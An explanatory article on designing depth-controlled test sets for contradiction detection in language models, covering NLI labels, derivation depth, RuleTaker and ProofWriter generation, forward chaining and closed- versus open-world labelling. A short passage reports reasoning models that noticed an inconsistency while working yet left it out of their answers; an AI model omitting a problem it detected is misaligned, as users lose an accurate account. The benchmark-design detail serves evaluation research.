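# Building depth-controlled test sets for contradiction detection in language models

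## What a depth-controlled test measures

Contradiction detection is the task of deciding whether two or more statements conflict. Researchers use it to evaluate language models, and developers build it into other tools, for instance to catch a chatbot that contradicts itself. Some contradictions are obvious from the wording, such as "the shop is open" and "the shop is not open", while others appear only when a reader combines several sentences. A depth-controlled test set is a collection of short problems in which the designer varies the number of inferences needed to get from the given sentences to the contradiction, and tries to keep everything else constant. If accuracy falls as that number rises, the extra inferences are the most likely cause.

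The format comes from natural language inference (NLI), a standard task in language processing. Each item has one or more premises, which the reader assumes are true, and a hypothesis to judge against them. The label is entailment if the premises prove the hypothesis, contradiction if they prove its negation, and neutral if they prove neither. *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes some datasets that have only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. Because non-entailment covers both contradiction and neutral, a score on those datasets is weak evidence of how well a model detects contradiction.

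De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) give two definitions of contradiction in *Finding Contradictions in Text*. Under the strict one, two sentences contradict each other if no possible world makes both true. Under the looser one, which they preferred for practical work, it is enough that the two are extremely unlikely to be true together. The looser definition counts "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" as a contradiction, even though both could be true if there were two boats. A depth-controlled test needs the strict definition because its designer has to count the steps in a proof, and judgments of plausibility don't have such steps.

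### Facts, rules and depth

The premises in these tests usually form a rule base, which is a set of stated facts and if-then rules for deriving further facts. A small rule base will serve as the running example.

- Fact: Ana is a courier.
- Rule 1: Couriers are licensed.
- Rule 2: Licensed people are insured.
- Rule 3: Insured people are not exempt.

Applying rule 1 to the fact gives "Ana is licensed". Rule 2 then gives "Ana is insured", and rule 3 gives "Ana is not exempt". This chain of rule applications is called a derivation. The depth of a statement is the number of successive rule applications in its shallowest derivation, so a stated fact has depth 0. *ReEfBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning efficiency, defines depth in much the same way. A contradiction has the same depth as the statement that the hypothesis denies.

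| Hypothesis | Label | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is not a courier | contradiction | 0 |
| Ana is not insured | contradiction | 2 |
| Ana is exempt | contradiction | 3 |
| Ana is insured | entailment | 2 |
| Ana is married | neutral | none |

"Ana is not a courier" and "Ana is exempt" have the same label, and both are short sentences about the same person. A reader needs only the top line to reject the first, but needs all four premises to reject the second. Deleting any one of them, whether a rule or the fact, leaves it undetermined whether Ana is exempt. The label then becomes neutral, provided that the test treats an unproved statement as unknown rather than false.

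### Judging a hypothesis, or noticing a conflict

If "Ana is exempt" is moved from the hypothesis to the premises, the premises become inconsistent, because they now state that Ana is exempt and also prove that she is not. Consistent premises contradict a hypothesis exactly when adding it to them produces an inconsistent set, so one run of a theorem prover can check for either a contradicted hypothesis or inconsistent premises. For a language model, the two tasks can be very different, because the prompt identifies the sentence to check when it is the hypothesis, but any sentence might be the false one when the conflict is among the premises, and the question in the prompt is often about something else.

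*Logic Haystacks* (Sileo, 2025) compares two tasks on the same material. In the first, models received a hypothesis and a long list of simple sentences that a theorem prover had found consistent, and they had to name the lines that contradicted the hypothesis. In the second, Sileo hid the hypothesis at a random place in the list and asked which lines contradicted each other. The conflicts were much harder to find in the second task, even when the padding consisted of unrelated essays. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and the Llama 3 family, are now old, but the comparison is unusually well controlled.

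A similar gap appears in newer models on less artificial material. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) took 91 tax cases and inserted a sentence that conflicted with a stated fact, for example that a couple files jointly when the stated fact is that they file separately. Six models had to compute the tax, or return no answer if the facts did not determine one. The four that were accurate on clean cases declined to answer only 0–15% of the contradictory ones. They usually returned the figure that would have been correct without the inserted sentence. When asked in a separate call whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, the same four models flagged 75–83% of the conflicts and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of clean cases. The contradiction between filing jointly and filing separately is about as shallow as a contradiction can be, so depth cannot explain the gap.

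Following a chain of rules and detecting a contradiction in it are different tasks, but their results are easy to confuse. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested sixteen open-weight models on chains of if-then rules. Most followed a chain of 128 steps almost perfectly. The paper then added a premise that denied a statement two steps along a five-step chain, asked about the end of the chain, and counted "Indeterminate" as the correct answer. Instruction-tuned models, which answer directly, scored almost zero. Reasoning-tuned models, which write out intermediate steps first, scored between 7.5% and 72.5%.

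The experiment cannot show that this is a failure to derive a two-step contradiction. The paper acknowledges that the prompt never tells the model to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict. In classical logic, inconsistent premises prove every statement, so "True" and "False" are both defensible answers. The correct answer is also always "True" on the clean chains and on the chains padded with irrelevant rules. A program that always printed "True" would therefore match the scores of gemma3:27b-it-qat, one of the larger models in the study, which were perfect on both kinds of chain and zero on conflicts.

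Telling the model that it may object helps with the first of these problems. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory relations among objects on an imaginary map and asked them either to infer a relation or to point out the inconsistency. Even with that option, success rates ranged from 9% for Llama-3-8B and 15% for GPT-4o to 99% for o4-mini, a 2025 model. Some reasoning models in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), which planted flaws in mathematical problems, caught an inconsistency while working but left it out of the answer.

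The first task, in which the model assigns one of three labels to a hypothesis given consistent premises, is therefore a more reliable test of depth. A designer who wants to use the second task should ask the model directly whether the premises conflict. Otherwise the score depends both on whether the model can derive a contradiction and on whether it tends to mention one.

### Why the designer varies the depth

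A detector that performs no inference, and answers "contradiction" whenever one sentence affirms a word that another negates or two numbers differ, might look quite capable on ordinary text. De Marneffe and colleagues collected 131 contradictions from newswire, Wikipedia and similar sources, and by their count about 56% arose from antonyms, negation or mismatched numbers. They call these kinds easy because a system can often detect them without full comprehension. A single accuracy figure on such a collection would not distinguish this detector from one that reaches some of its answers by inference.

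Splitting the score by depth can distinguish guessing from a systematic error. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020), the paper behind the RuleTaker dataset, describes a model trained only on questions that a stated fact could settle. On true-or-false questions up to depth 5, the model scored 53.5% overall, which is close to chance, but it scored 100% at depth 0 and 11% at depth 5. A model that guessed would have stayed near 50% at every depth. This model had learned to look up stated facts, and because the dataset labels a statement false if it cannot be proved, the model was presumably treating every derived fact as false too.

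Varying the depth is not enough by itself, though, as the Ana example shows. The hypothesis is "Ana is exempt", and rule 3 contains the words "not exempt", so the word-spotting detector gets this item right at depth 3, just as it gets "Ana is not a courier" right at depth 0. Its accuracy would be flat across depths, as a perfect reasoner's would be. To tell them apart, the test needs a twin item that changes the fact to "Ana is a cook" and keeps everything else the same. The correct label is now neutral, because the new fact doesn't start the chain of rules. A detector that infers will change its answer, but the word-spotter won't, because the opposed words are still there.

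### Checks that depend on a detector

Depth matters in practice because people use contradictions to find errors they could not find otherwise. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) considers cases where nobody can judge whether an AI system's answer is correct, either because the system is better than any human at the task or because the facts are not yet known. Its answers can still be compared with one another. If a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A violation proves that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though not which. The paper uses rules under which every violation is a real error, and accepts that they will miss other errors.

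Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, apply the idea to ordinary prose. They reason that facts a model has learned will recur across its answers and invented ones will vary, so they ask it the same question again, 20 times in their experiments. In one version of the method, an NLI classifier takes each new answer as the premise and each sentence of the original answer as the hypothesis. Each sentence's score is its average probability of contradiction across the new answers. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of tools for detecting invented statements, includes the method and rates a whole response by its worst sentence.

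Any such check can find only the contradictions that its detector can find. Suppose an assistant has asserted, in five separate answers, that Ana is a courier, each of the three rules, and that Ana is exempt. Any four of these claims can be true together, but all five cannot. A check that compares answers two at a time will find nothing, however good its classifier. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a set of claims can be compatible pair by pair and still be jointly inconsistent. Its method searches for minimal unsatisfiable subsets, which are groups of claims that conflict as a whole but stop conflicting if any one claim is removed. The group in Ana's case has five members, while the group made up of "Ana is a courier" and "Ana is not a courier" has two.

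SelfCheckGPT avoids part of this trouble because its premise is a whole passage rather than a single sentence. But it still depends on the classifier's ability to carry out the derivation inside that passage. If the classifier is reliable only at depth 0, finding no contradictions means only that the passage contains no depth-0 conflicts, though users may assume it rules out deeper ones too. Researchers have begun to score sets of answers directly. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a model several related questions with shared premises and measures whether all the answers can be true together. *LogiConBench* generates sets of statements from graphs of controllable depth, and the best of 14 models reached only 34% exact accuracy on the harder of its two tasks.

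### Why the sentences are synthetic

People wrote inference problems with several premises long before anyone generated them by the thousand. *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set* is MacCartney's machine-readable version of 346 problems that a research consortium published in 1996. In one problem, the premises are that neither leading tenor comes cheap and that Pavarotti is one of the leading tenors. Together they contradict the hypothesis that Pavarotti is a leading tenor who comes cheap. Only 31 of the 346 problems have the answer "No", and more than half have a single premise. The number of premises can't be used as a measure of depth either, because MacCartney marks some second premises as unnecessary.

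*Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (Lai, Bisk and Hockenmaier, 2017) presents a larger dataset of 10,000 items. Each item pairs four captions of one photograph, written by four different people, with a hypothesis that crowdworkers labelled. In 21.8% of the development items, no single caption yields the label that all four yield together, so those items require combining captions. But the dataset doesn't control how many steps this takes, and annotators often disagreed about the labels. On neutral items, an average of only 42% of individual judgments matched the final label. If a model did worse on some items than on others, depth would be one of several possible explanations.

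A generated rule base removes most of that doubt. The program that writes the sentences also derives what follows from them, so the designer has the correct label and a proof of it before testing any model. The designer can also lengthen the proof by one step, or replace the courier with a cook, without changing anything else. Human annotators could not do this reliably at depth 5, let alone across thousands of items.

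Controlling depth with rules can make a test's language less natural. Liu and colleagues warn that rule-generated datasets can fall into repetitive patterns, and Sileo concedes that simplified English may miss much of how people reason in natural language. Crowdworkers' writing is also flawed, because it contains statistical patterns that let models guess labels. Still, *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) found that human-constructed items were much better training data than automatically constructed ones. Those automatic items came from news text and Wikipedia rather than rule bases, so the result suggests a risk for rule-generated items but doesn't measure it.

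The more serious loss in synthetic items is background knowledge. De Marneffe and colleagues give an example in which a report says police defused some rockets while about 100 people were working in the plant, and a second statement claims that 100 people were injured. Readers see the conflict because they know that a defused rocket does not go off, and that a rocket that does not go off injures nobody. Neither rule is in the text, and someone could write them out as two steps or, in finer detail, as five. A synthetic item includes all the rules it needs, which gives it a definite depth but also makes it very different from the rocket example.

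## Generating a rule base and everything that follows from it

To state the depth of a contradiction, a designer must know everything the premises imply. RuleTaker, the dataset from Clark and colleagues, makes this possible by keeping each rule base very small. A program writes random facts and rules in a formal notation, derives all their consequences, picks questions from the results, and then translates everything into English.

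### A small vocabulary for each rule base

RuleTaker has two types of rule base. One describes people by their attributes, as in "Erin is young". The other describes animals and adds relations between them, as in "The cat chases the dog". The program takes its words from fixed pools, which Clark and colleagues list in an appendix.

| | People | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 8, including Anne and Bob | 10, including the cat and the bald eagle |
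| Attributes | 14, including young and furry | 10, including big and cold |
| Relations | none | 6: likes, chases, eats, sees, visits, needs |

For each rule base, the program first draws a small random subset of each pool, for example four people and seven attributes, and builds every sentence from it. This makes words recur, so the facts are more likely to match a rule's conditions and the rule can apply. Suppose the program writes eight different facts about people and one rule that requires somebody to be both young and round. With all 8 names and 14 attributes, there are 112 possible facts, and an average of 0.04 people would satisfy the rule. With four names and seven attributes, there are 28 possible facts, and the average rises to 0.30.

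The paper gives two versions of the generator's settings. According to the main text, a rule base about people has seven attributes, and any rule base has one to nine rules. The appendix gives one to five attributes and one to eight rules. Both give one to sixteen facts. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) reissued RuleTaker with some repairs and much richer annotations, and kept the same distribution of facts and rules. A structured copy of that release on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face includes rule bases with nine rules, and some that give one person seven attributes. The main text is therefore the better guide to these two settings.

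### Writing the facts and rules

A fact consists of either a name and an attribute or two names joined by a relation. Each fact also has a sign that marks whether it is negative. In the animal rule bases, the program writes an attribute with probability 0.3 and a relation with probability 0.7. Half of each dataset comes from rule bases with no negation. In the other half, each fact, condition or conclusion has a 20% chance of being negative.

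A rule has one or two conditions and a single conclusion. The program writes it from left to right and follows three restrictions.

1. The subject of the first condition is a variable ("someone" or "something") with probability 0.8. Otherwise it is a name, which produces a rule about one individual, such as "If Bob is not green then Bob is nice".
2. The object of a relation is always a name.
3. Every later subject, including the conclusion's, repeats a variable or name that has already appeared in the rule.

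In the appendix's example, the program starts with the condition "something loves the cat". It then uses "the cat" as the subject of a second condition, "the cat is not happy". The subject of the conclusion, "it loves the dog", is the variable again, so "it" refers to "something". Without the third restriction, the conclusion could be about someone the conditions never mention.

The restrictions also limit each rule to one variable. RuleTaker therefore cannot express a general rule such as "if one person is older than a second, and the second is older than a third, then the first is older than the third". Clark and colleagues avoided rules with several variables because such rules are hard to write in fluent English.

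Choices like these can leave gaps in what a model learns. When Clark and colleagues tried their trained models on hand-written rules about electric circuits, the models trained on deeper questions did worst on the most complex set. Almost all the failures involved conclusions of rules whose conditions did not hold, particularly where the conclusion's subject was not the subject of any condition. For example, one rule concludes that a bell is ringing when its circuit carries a current. The bell is the subject of the conclusion but appears in the conditions only as an object. The generator rarely produces such examples.

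Translation into English uses templates. A rule that makes young, round people kind can come out in any of these forms:

- If someone is young and round then they are kind.
- All young, round people are kind.
- Young, round people are kind.

The program picks a template at random for each rule, but the second and third forms are available only when the rule contains nothing but attributes. Further adjustments, such as replacing a repeated noun with a pronoun, make the sentences more fluent.

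Random generation can also produce the same rule twice. One rule base in the Hugging Face copy contains both "Smart, blue things are quiet" and "All blue, smart things are quiet". Deleting just one of them doesn't change what follows from the rule base, so neither is a necessary premise, even though a proof may use one of them. A designer who wants every sentence in a proof to be necessary has to remove such duplicates.

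The original generator was a Lisp program. AllenAI's *ruletaker* is a later Python version that reads the grammar and its probabilities from a file, so a designer can change them without rewriting the program. Unlike in the published grammar, facts in its sample grammar are never negative, and each subject in a rule is chosen independently of the others, which drops the third restriction above. Running the tool with the sample grammar would therefore not reproduce the original dataset.

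### Forward chaining

Once it has a rule base, the program derives everything that follows by forward chaining. It applies every rule it can to the known facts, adds the conclusions to those facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. For rules without negation, the procedure looks like this:

```
known = the stated facts, each with depth 0
round = 0
repeat:
    round = round + 1
    new = empty set
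    for each rule, and each name that could replace its variable:
        if all the conditions are in known
        and the conclusion is not in known:
            add the conclusion to new
    add everything in new to known, with depth = round
until new is empty
```

A short example shows the rounds. These six sentences come, slightly reworded, from a sample of 13 in the documentation of the AllenAI tool.

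- Fact 1: The lion likes the cow.
- Fact 2: The mouse sees the squirrel.
- Rule 1: If something likes the cow then it is cold.
- Rule 2: If something is cold then it is nice.
- Rule 3: If something is nice and cold then it is green.
- Rule 4: If something sees the rabbit then it is red.

| Round | Rule applied | New fact | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | Facts 1 and 2 | 0 |
| 1 | Rule 1 | The lion is cold | 1 |
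| 2 | Rule 2 | The lion is nice | 2 |
| 3 | Rule 3 | The lion is green | 3 |
| 4 | none | none, so the program stops | |

Rule 3 cannot apply until round 3, because one of its conditions, that the lion is cold, is available after round 1, but the other only after round 2. A derived fact is always one level deeper than the deepest condition in its shallowest proof. Rule 4 never applies, because the mouse sees the squirrel and nobody sees the rabbit. The seven sentences left out of the sample would have added no derived facts.

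The depths are correct because the procedure holds back new facts until the end of each round. If the program added each conclusion to the known facts immediately, it would derive all three facts about the lion in a single pass through rules 1, 2 and 3 and record a depth of 1 for each. The final list of facts would be the same, but useless for controlling depth.

Forward chaining always finishes because every round except the last adds at least one fact, and a finite vocabulary allows only a finite number of facts. With four animals, five attributes and three relations, there are 20 possible positive facts about attributes and 48 about relations, counting those that relate an animal to itself.

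To find every proof, and not only the facts and their depths, the program also has to record each rule application that reaches a fact it already has. Clark and colleagues kept all the proofs to identify the sentences that appear in every proof of a statement, which are the ones whose removal makes the statement unprovable.

Negative conditions restrict the order in which the program can apply rules. RuleTaker treats "not kind" as satisfied when "kind" cannot be proved, so the program must finish applying every rule that could help prove "kind" before it tests the condition. If "kind" depends on "not kind", no such order exists, and the program rejects the rule base.

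### Rejecting rule bases

The generator cannot set the depth of a rule base directly, so it uses a method called generate-and-test. It writes a rule base at random, runs forward chaining, and checks whether the deepest derived fact is at least as deep as the target. If it isn't, the generator discards the whole rule base and starts again. The lion's rule base would pass for a target depth of 3 but fail for a target of 5.

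The program also discards inconsistent rule bases. If the example had a fifth rule, "If something is cold then it is not green", forward chaining would derive "The lion is not green" in round 2 and "The lion is green" in round 3, so the program would discard the rule base. RuleTaker therefore has no conflicting premises, apart from a few that the AllenAI documentation says were included by accident. Clark and colleagues left the question of how models behave on inconsistent rule bases for later work.

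RuleTaker can therefore test whether a model recognises that the premises contradict a hypothesis, but not whether it notices a conflict within the premises. To test the second ability, a designer could collect the inconsistent rule bases instead of deleting them. These would need sorting, because the conflicts arise by chance and the generator does not control the depth of either side. In the lion example, one side of the conflict has depth 2 and the other has depth 3.

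### Choosing the questions

Each question is a statement that the model must judge true or false. For a dataset with target depth *d*, the program takes up to four groups of questions from every rule base, with *d* + 1 questions in each group. The first group contains stated or derived facts, one for each depth from 0 to *d*. The second contains negations of facts, again one for each depth. The remaining questions use positive statements that the program could not prove. It leaves half of these unchanged and negates the other half.

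The total is 4(*d* + 1) questions, or 4 for a target depth of 0 and 24 for a target depth of 5. The following examples could come from the lion's rule base.

| Question | RuleTaker's answer | What the premises prove |
|---|---|---|
| The lion is nice | true | the statement, at depth 2 |
| The lion is not nice | false | its negation, at depth 2 |
| The mouse is red | false | neither |
| The squirrel does not like the cow | true | neither |

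The last two answers follow from the closed-world assumption, under which anything unprovable counts as false. Of the four questions, only "The lion is not nice" strictly contradicts the premises. "The mouse is red" has the same answer but is compatible with the premises.

About a quarter of RuleTaker's questions are contradictions by this design, so an overall score is a poor measure of how well a model handles them. The "false" label doesn't identify them either, because half of the statements with that label are ones the premises leave open. To extract the contradictions, a designer needs to know how the program chose each question, or whether it found a proof of the statement's negation.

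The program also tries to take half of the statements it cannot prove from the conclusions of rules whose conditions are not met, such as "The mouse is red". Rule 4 mentions being red, so a model can't dismiss this statement just by checking whether any rule mentions that property. It has to check whether the mouse sees the rabbit.

Clark and colleagues describe negating half of the unprovable statements as a way to add diversity, but it also removes a shortcut. Without this step, every negative question about a rule base with no negation would be false, so a model could answer those questions by looking for the word "not". The extra questions make "not" appear about equally often with either answer.

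### From rule bases to datasets

Clark and colleagues built five datasets of 100,000 questions each, with maximum question depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Later papers usually call them D0, D1, D2, D3 and D5. Each dataset has 25,000 questions from each of the four kinds of rule base (people or animals, with or without negation). The split is 70% training, 10% development and 20% test, and no rule base appears in more than one part. Splitting individual questions at random could have tested a model on rule bases it had already seen in training.

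Tafjord and colleagues report statistics for their reissued datasets. The figures below are for the closed-world versions.

| Dataset | Rule bases | Mean number of derived facts | Deepest derived fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 27,020 | 1.0 | 8 |
| D1 | 12,965 | 1.9 | 6 |
| D2 | 9,138 | 3.3 | 5 |
| D3 | 7,067 | 5.1 | 7 |
| D5 | 4,935 | 9.8 | 10 |

Any rule base can meet a target depth of 0, so D0 roughly shows what the generator produces when nothing selects for depth. On average, only one new fact follows from a D0 rule base. D5 rule bases yield nearly ten times as many, because a random rule base is unlikely to reach depth 5 unless many of its rules apply.

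The selected rule bases are also longer. Choosing 1–16 facts and 1–9 rules uniformly should give about 13.5 sentences on average, but Clark and colleagues count about 19 in the part of the original D5 test set without negation. A model that does better on D0 than on D5 might therefore be struggling with longer texts or the larger number of possible inferences, rather than with depth. Comparing questions of different depths within D5 is safer, because each of its rule bases can provide questions at every depth from 0 to 5.

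The number in a dataset's name limits the depth of its questions, not of its rule bases, as the last column shows. The program rejects rule bases that are too shallow but keeps those that are deeper than necessary. For example, at least one rule base in D0 has a derived fact at depth 8, although no question in D0 is about anything deeper than a stated fact.

D5 has about 20 questions per rule base, so its 20,000 or so test questions come from about 1,000 rule bases. Questions about the same rule base share the same sentences, and a model that misreads one rule may get several of those questions wrong. So an error margin that treats all 20,000 answers as independent will be too narrow.

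### ProofWriter's stored proofs

RuleTaker's files already included proofs for its questions, and *PROVER* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) trained a model to reproduce them. PROVER's proofs are graphs that link facts to rules and rules to other rules, but omit the statements derived along the way. In the lion example, the graph would connect rule 1 directly to rule 2 without including the statement that the lion is cold.

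Tafjord and colleagues put these intermediate conclusions into the graph. An arrow runs from a fact to a rule when the fact satisfies one of the rule's conditions, and from a rule to the fact it produces. Facts and rules therefore alternate along every path. Tafjord and colleagues also supply all the proofs of every derived fact, including facts that no question mentions.

On the dataset's page, Tafjord and colleagues write proofs as bracketed strings. Each stated fact has a label beginning with "triple" and each intermediate or final conclusion has one beginning with "int". In this notation, the proof that the lion is nice is:

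```
((triple1) -> (rule1 % int2)) -> (rule2 % int1)
```

Here triple1 is the stated fact that the lion likes the cow. Applying rule 1 to it gives int2, "The lion is cold", and applying rule 2 to int2 gives int1, "The lion is nice". The percent sign attaches a rule to its conclusion. A separate list gives the English sentence for each "int" label, so a program can check a model's proof one step at a time.

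Many statements have more than one proof, and the files join the alternatives with "OR". In one rule base in the Hugging Face copy, "Charlie is rough" is a stated fact, but it also follows from rules applied to other facts about Charlie. Its depth is still 0. Some questions in D5 have more than 3,000 proofs. Totals can get this large because the alternatives at each step multiply. For example, a chain of five steps, with five ways of making each step, has 3,125 proofs.

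The release has separate folders for the closed-world and open-world versions, each with a folder for every depth. The code in LogiTorch, a library for loading such datasets, shows that each line of the main files holds one rule base, with its facts, rules, questions and proofs. Every question has a field for its depth. The list of derived facts is probably the most useful part for a designer of contradiction tests, because negating any of these facts gives a contradiction of known depth. A rule base in D5 has about ten to choose from.

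A second group of files contains "staged" rule bases, which Tafjord and colleagues made to train a model that derives one fact at a time. Each stage adds a derived fact to the premises. For instance, adding "The lion is nice" to the example reduces the depth of "The lion is green" from 3 to 2, because rule 3 now needs only one fact that the premises don't state. The hypothesis "The lion is not green" is still a contradiction, but at a shallower depth. Such pairs differ almost only in depth, although the shallower version is one sentence longer.

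For each statement that is not provable, the open-world files also list every fact that would make it provable if added alone. Tafjord and colleagues use these lists to test abduction, the task of finding a missing premise. For "The mouse is red", one missing fact is "The mouse sees the rabbit". If a designer replaced "squirrel" with "rabbit" in fact 2, the hypothesis "The mouse is not red" would change from neutral to a contradiction at depth 1.

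## How the treatment of negation changes the labels

In RuleTaker, the correct answer to "The mouse is red" is "false", even though the premises do not rule it out. The premises about Ana also leave "Ana is married" open, but the label for that statement was neutral. The two labels reflect different assumptions about missing information, and a designer has to choose one of these assumptions before working out any answers.

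Under the closed-world assumption, anything the premises do not prove counts as false. People read a train timetable this way when they assume that no train runs at noon because none is listed. Under the open-world assumption, a statement is false only if the premises prove its negation, and a statement they neither prove nor disprove is unknown. This is the safer way to read a patient's notes that do not mention an allergy.

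The choice also affects the meaning of "not". With explicit negation, "Ana is not exempt" needs support from a stated fact or a rule, like any other statement. With negation as failure, it holds if every attempt to prove that Ana is exempt fails. RuleTaker and the closed-world version of ProofWriter use negation as failure, while ProofWriter's open-world version uses explicit negation.

The table below labels five hypotheses under both assumptions. The "courier" columns use the original four premises, and the "cook" columns change the fact to "Ana is a cook".

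| Hypothesis | Open world, courier | Open world, cook | Closed world, courier | Closed world, cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is insured | true | unknown | true | false |
| Ana is not insured | false | unknown | false | true |
| Ana is exempt | false | unknown | false | false |
| Ana is tall | unknown | unknown | false | false |
| Ana is not tall | unknown | unknown | true | true |

The premises don't mention height, so "Ana is tall" is unknown in an open world and false in a closed one. The row for "Ana is exempt" matters more for contradiction. In an open world, its label changes when Ana becomes a cook, so the pair of items can expose a word-spotter. In a closed world, the label is "false" both times, so the pair cannot separate a word-spotter from a model that reasons correctly.

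Negation as failure can also change which facts the premises prove. Suppose rule 2 becomes "Licensed people who are not suspended are insured". With negation as failure, Ana is insured, because nothing proves that she is suspended. With explicit negation, it is unknown whether she is insured, because nothing proves that she is not suspended. Adding the fact "Ana is suspended" would cancel the closed-world conclusion that she is insured, whereas in ordinary logic a new premise never cancels a conclusion. A closed-world contradiction can therefore depend on the absence of a sentence, so a designer who pads the premises with extra facts has to recompute the labels.

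Such conditions also make depth harder to interpret. Tafjord and colleagues treat "Ana is not suspended" as a starting point of the proof, like the stated facts, so it adds no rule application. But a reader may have to try several rules before concluding that none of them proves Ana is suspended.

### What "false" covers in a closed world

RuleTaker also records a depth for statements that the premises leave open, which make up half of its "false" answers, but this depth measures a failed search for a proof. If Ana is a cook, a search for a proof that she is insured works backwards from "insured" to "licensed" to "courier", then stops because no premise makes her a courier. "Ana is insured" therefore has the answer "false" and a depth of 2. If Ana is a courier, "Ana is not insured" has the same answer and depth but, unlike the first statement, contradicts the premises.

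Clark and colleagues give the exact rule in a footnote. One unmet condition defeats an attempted proof, so they take the depth of the shallowest branch that fails. If several proofs are possible, all of them must fail, so they take the largest of these depths.

Averaging accuracy over the two kinds of "false" can hide the weakness that the test is meant to find. A model that cannot follow two rules in succession will correctly answer "false" for Ana the cook, because it will find no proof that she is insured, but the same inability will make it answer incorrectly for Ana the courier.

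Some unproved statements require no search. *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers* (Gaskell, Miao and colleagues, 2022) reports that for 20% of RuleTaker's test questions, no stated fact or rule conclusion matches the question. "Ana is tall" would be one of these, and a model can answer it by detecting that "tall" never appears.

ProofWriter's published results fix part of this problem by putting questions without a proof in a separate row, with no depth. Its open-world version goes further, because every "false" answer has a proof of the opposite statement. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) uses the open-world version because its experiments need a proof for each answer and, according to the paper, closed-world "false" answers lack one. That overstates the problem, since when a closed-world question negates a provable fact, the proof of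 that fact shows that the answer is "false".

### Filtering out the unproved statements

The obvious fix is to keep only the questions that negate a provable fact. Each of these is a real contradiction and has the same depth as the fact it negates. This filter keeps "Ana is not insured" and removes "Ana is tall".

The filter also creates a new shortcut. In a rule base without negation, every provable fact is a positive sentence. The entailments are these facts, so none of them contains "not", but every contradiction made this way does. A program that looked for "not" would score 100% at every depth. RuleTaker includes negated unprovable statements, such as "Ana is not tall", which block this shortcut, but the filter removes them.

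Putting the removed items back with the label "neutral" helps only partly. Suppose a test has equal numbers of the three labels, and a program answers "contradiction" whenever an item contains "not" and "entailment" otherwise. It would get every neutral item wrong and everything else right, scoring 67% overall and 100% on contradictions.

Removing the cue requires premises that can prove negative statements, such as rule 3, "Insured people are not exempt". "Ana is exempt" is then a contradiction without "not", and "Ana is not exempt" is an entailment that contains "not". But ProofWriter's closed-world version bans negated facts and negative conclusions, so it cannot include rule 3. The ban makes sense there, because "Ana is exempt" would be false with or without the rule. With the ban, every contradiction in the closed-world version contains "not", even in rule bases with negated conditions.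 The premises can also never be inconsistent, because they can't prove a negative statement that would conflict with a positive one.

ProofWriter's open-world version allows negative facts and conclusions, and LogicNLI, another dataset built from generated rules, also uses open-world labels. But allowing negative facts and conclusions is not enough to balance the labels. If derived facts were negative as often as the conclusions that RuleTaker's generator produces, only about one contradiction in ten would lack "not". A designer should aim for half of the contradictions at each depth to lack it.

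### The faults that ProofWriter repaired

Tafjord and colleagues found three faults in RuleTaker's rule bases with negation. The first was that the rule bases contained negated facts and negative conclusions, which are redundant in a closed world and break the formal rules of Datalog, the logic language the dataset is based on.

The second fault was a variable that appeared only in a negated condition, as in "If someone is not blue then Bob is happy". Whether this rule applies depends on who counts as "someone". If everyone named in the premises is blue, the rule does not apply. Adding the unrelated fact "Carl is tall" would then imply that Bob is happy, because Carl is a new person who cannot be proved to be blue.

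The third was a bug in the program that checked for stratification. A rule base is stratified if its properties fit into levels such that a rule's negated conditions always come from a lower level than its conclusion, and its positive conditions from the same level or a lower one. These two rules are stratified:

- Couriers are licensed.
- People who are not licensed are barred.

"Licensed" goes on the first level and "barred" on the second. The program finishes working out who is licensed before it applies the second rule, so it never bars Ana the courier by mistake. The next two rules are not stratified:

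- People who are not insured are exempt.
- People who are not exempt are insured.

Each property would have to be on a lower level than the other, which is impossible. If the premises contain nothing else about Ana's insurance or exemption, she could be exempt and not insured, or insured and not exempt. Both outcomes satisfy the rules, so "Ana is exempt" has no single correct label. The bug let a few rule bases of this kind into RuleTaker.

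*Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways logicians have proposed to handle such loops. On whether Ana is exempt, one gives "yes" because she is exempt in at least one outcome, and another gives "no" because it requires her to be exempt in every outcome. A third gives "undefined". The fourth, the search procedure of the programming language Prolog, would run forever. All four give the same answer when there is no loop, so a designer who excludes loops doesn't have to choose among them.

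For the closed-world version, Tafjord and colleagues generated new rule bases without any of the three faults. For the open-world version, they replaced negation as failure with explicit negation and recomputed every answer as true, false or unknown. They also regenerated the rule bases that contained negation to ensure they were stratified, but kept negative facts and conclusions.

Scores on the two versions can differ considerably. Tafjord and colleagues trained models on questions up to depth 3 and tested them at depth 5. Their largest model, when producing an answer and its whole proof at once, correctly answered 72.9% of the depth-5 questions in the closed-world version and 93.7% in the open-world version. The rule bases also differ, so the choice of a closed- or open-world assumption may not account for the whole gap, but depth curves from the two versions are clearly not interchangeable.

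### Open-world labels depend on the permitted inferences

Even in an open world, forward chaining misses some contradictions. For example, it derives nothing from rule 3 and the fact "Bo is exempt", because it applies rules only from conditions to conclusions. ProofWriter's method would therefore label "Bo is insured" unknown. But in classical logic the premises contradict this hypothesis, because if Bo were insured, rule 3 would make Bo not exempt, which conflicts with the stated fact.

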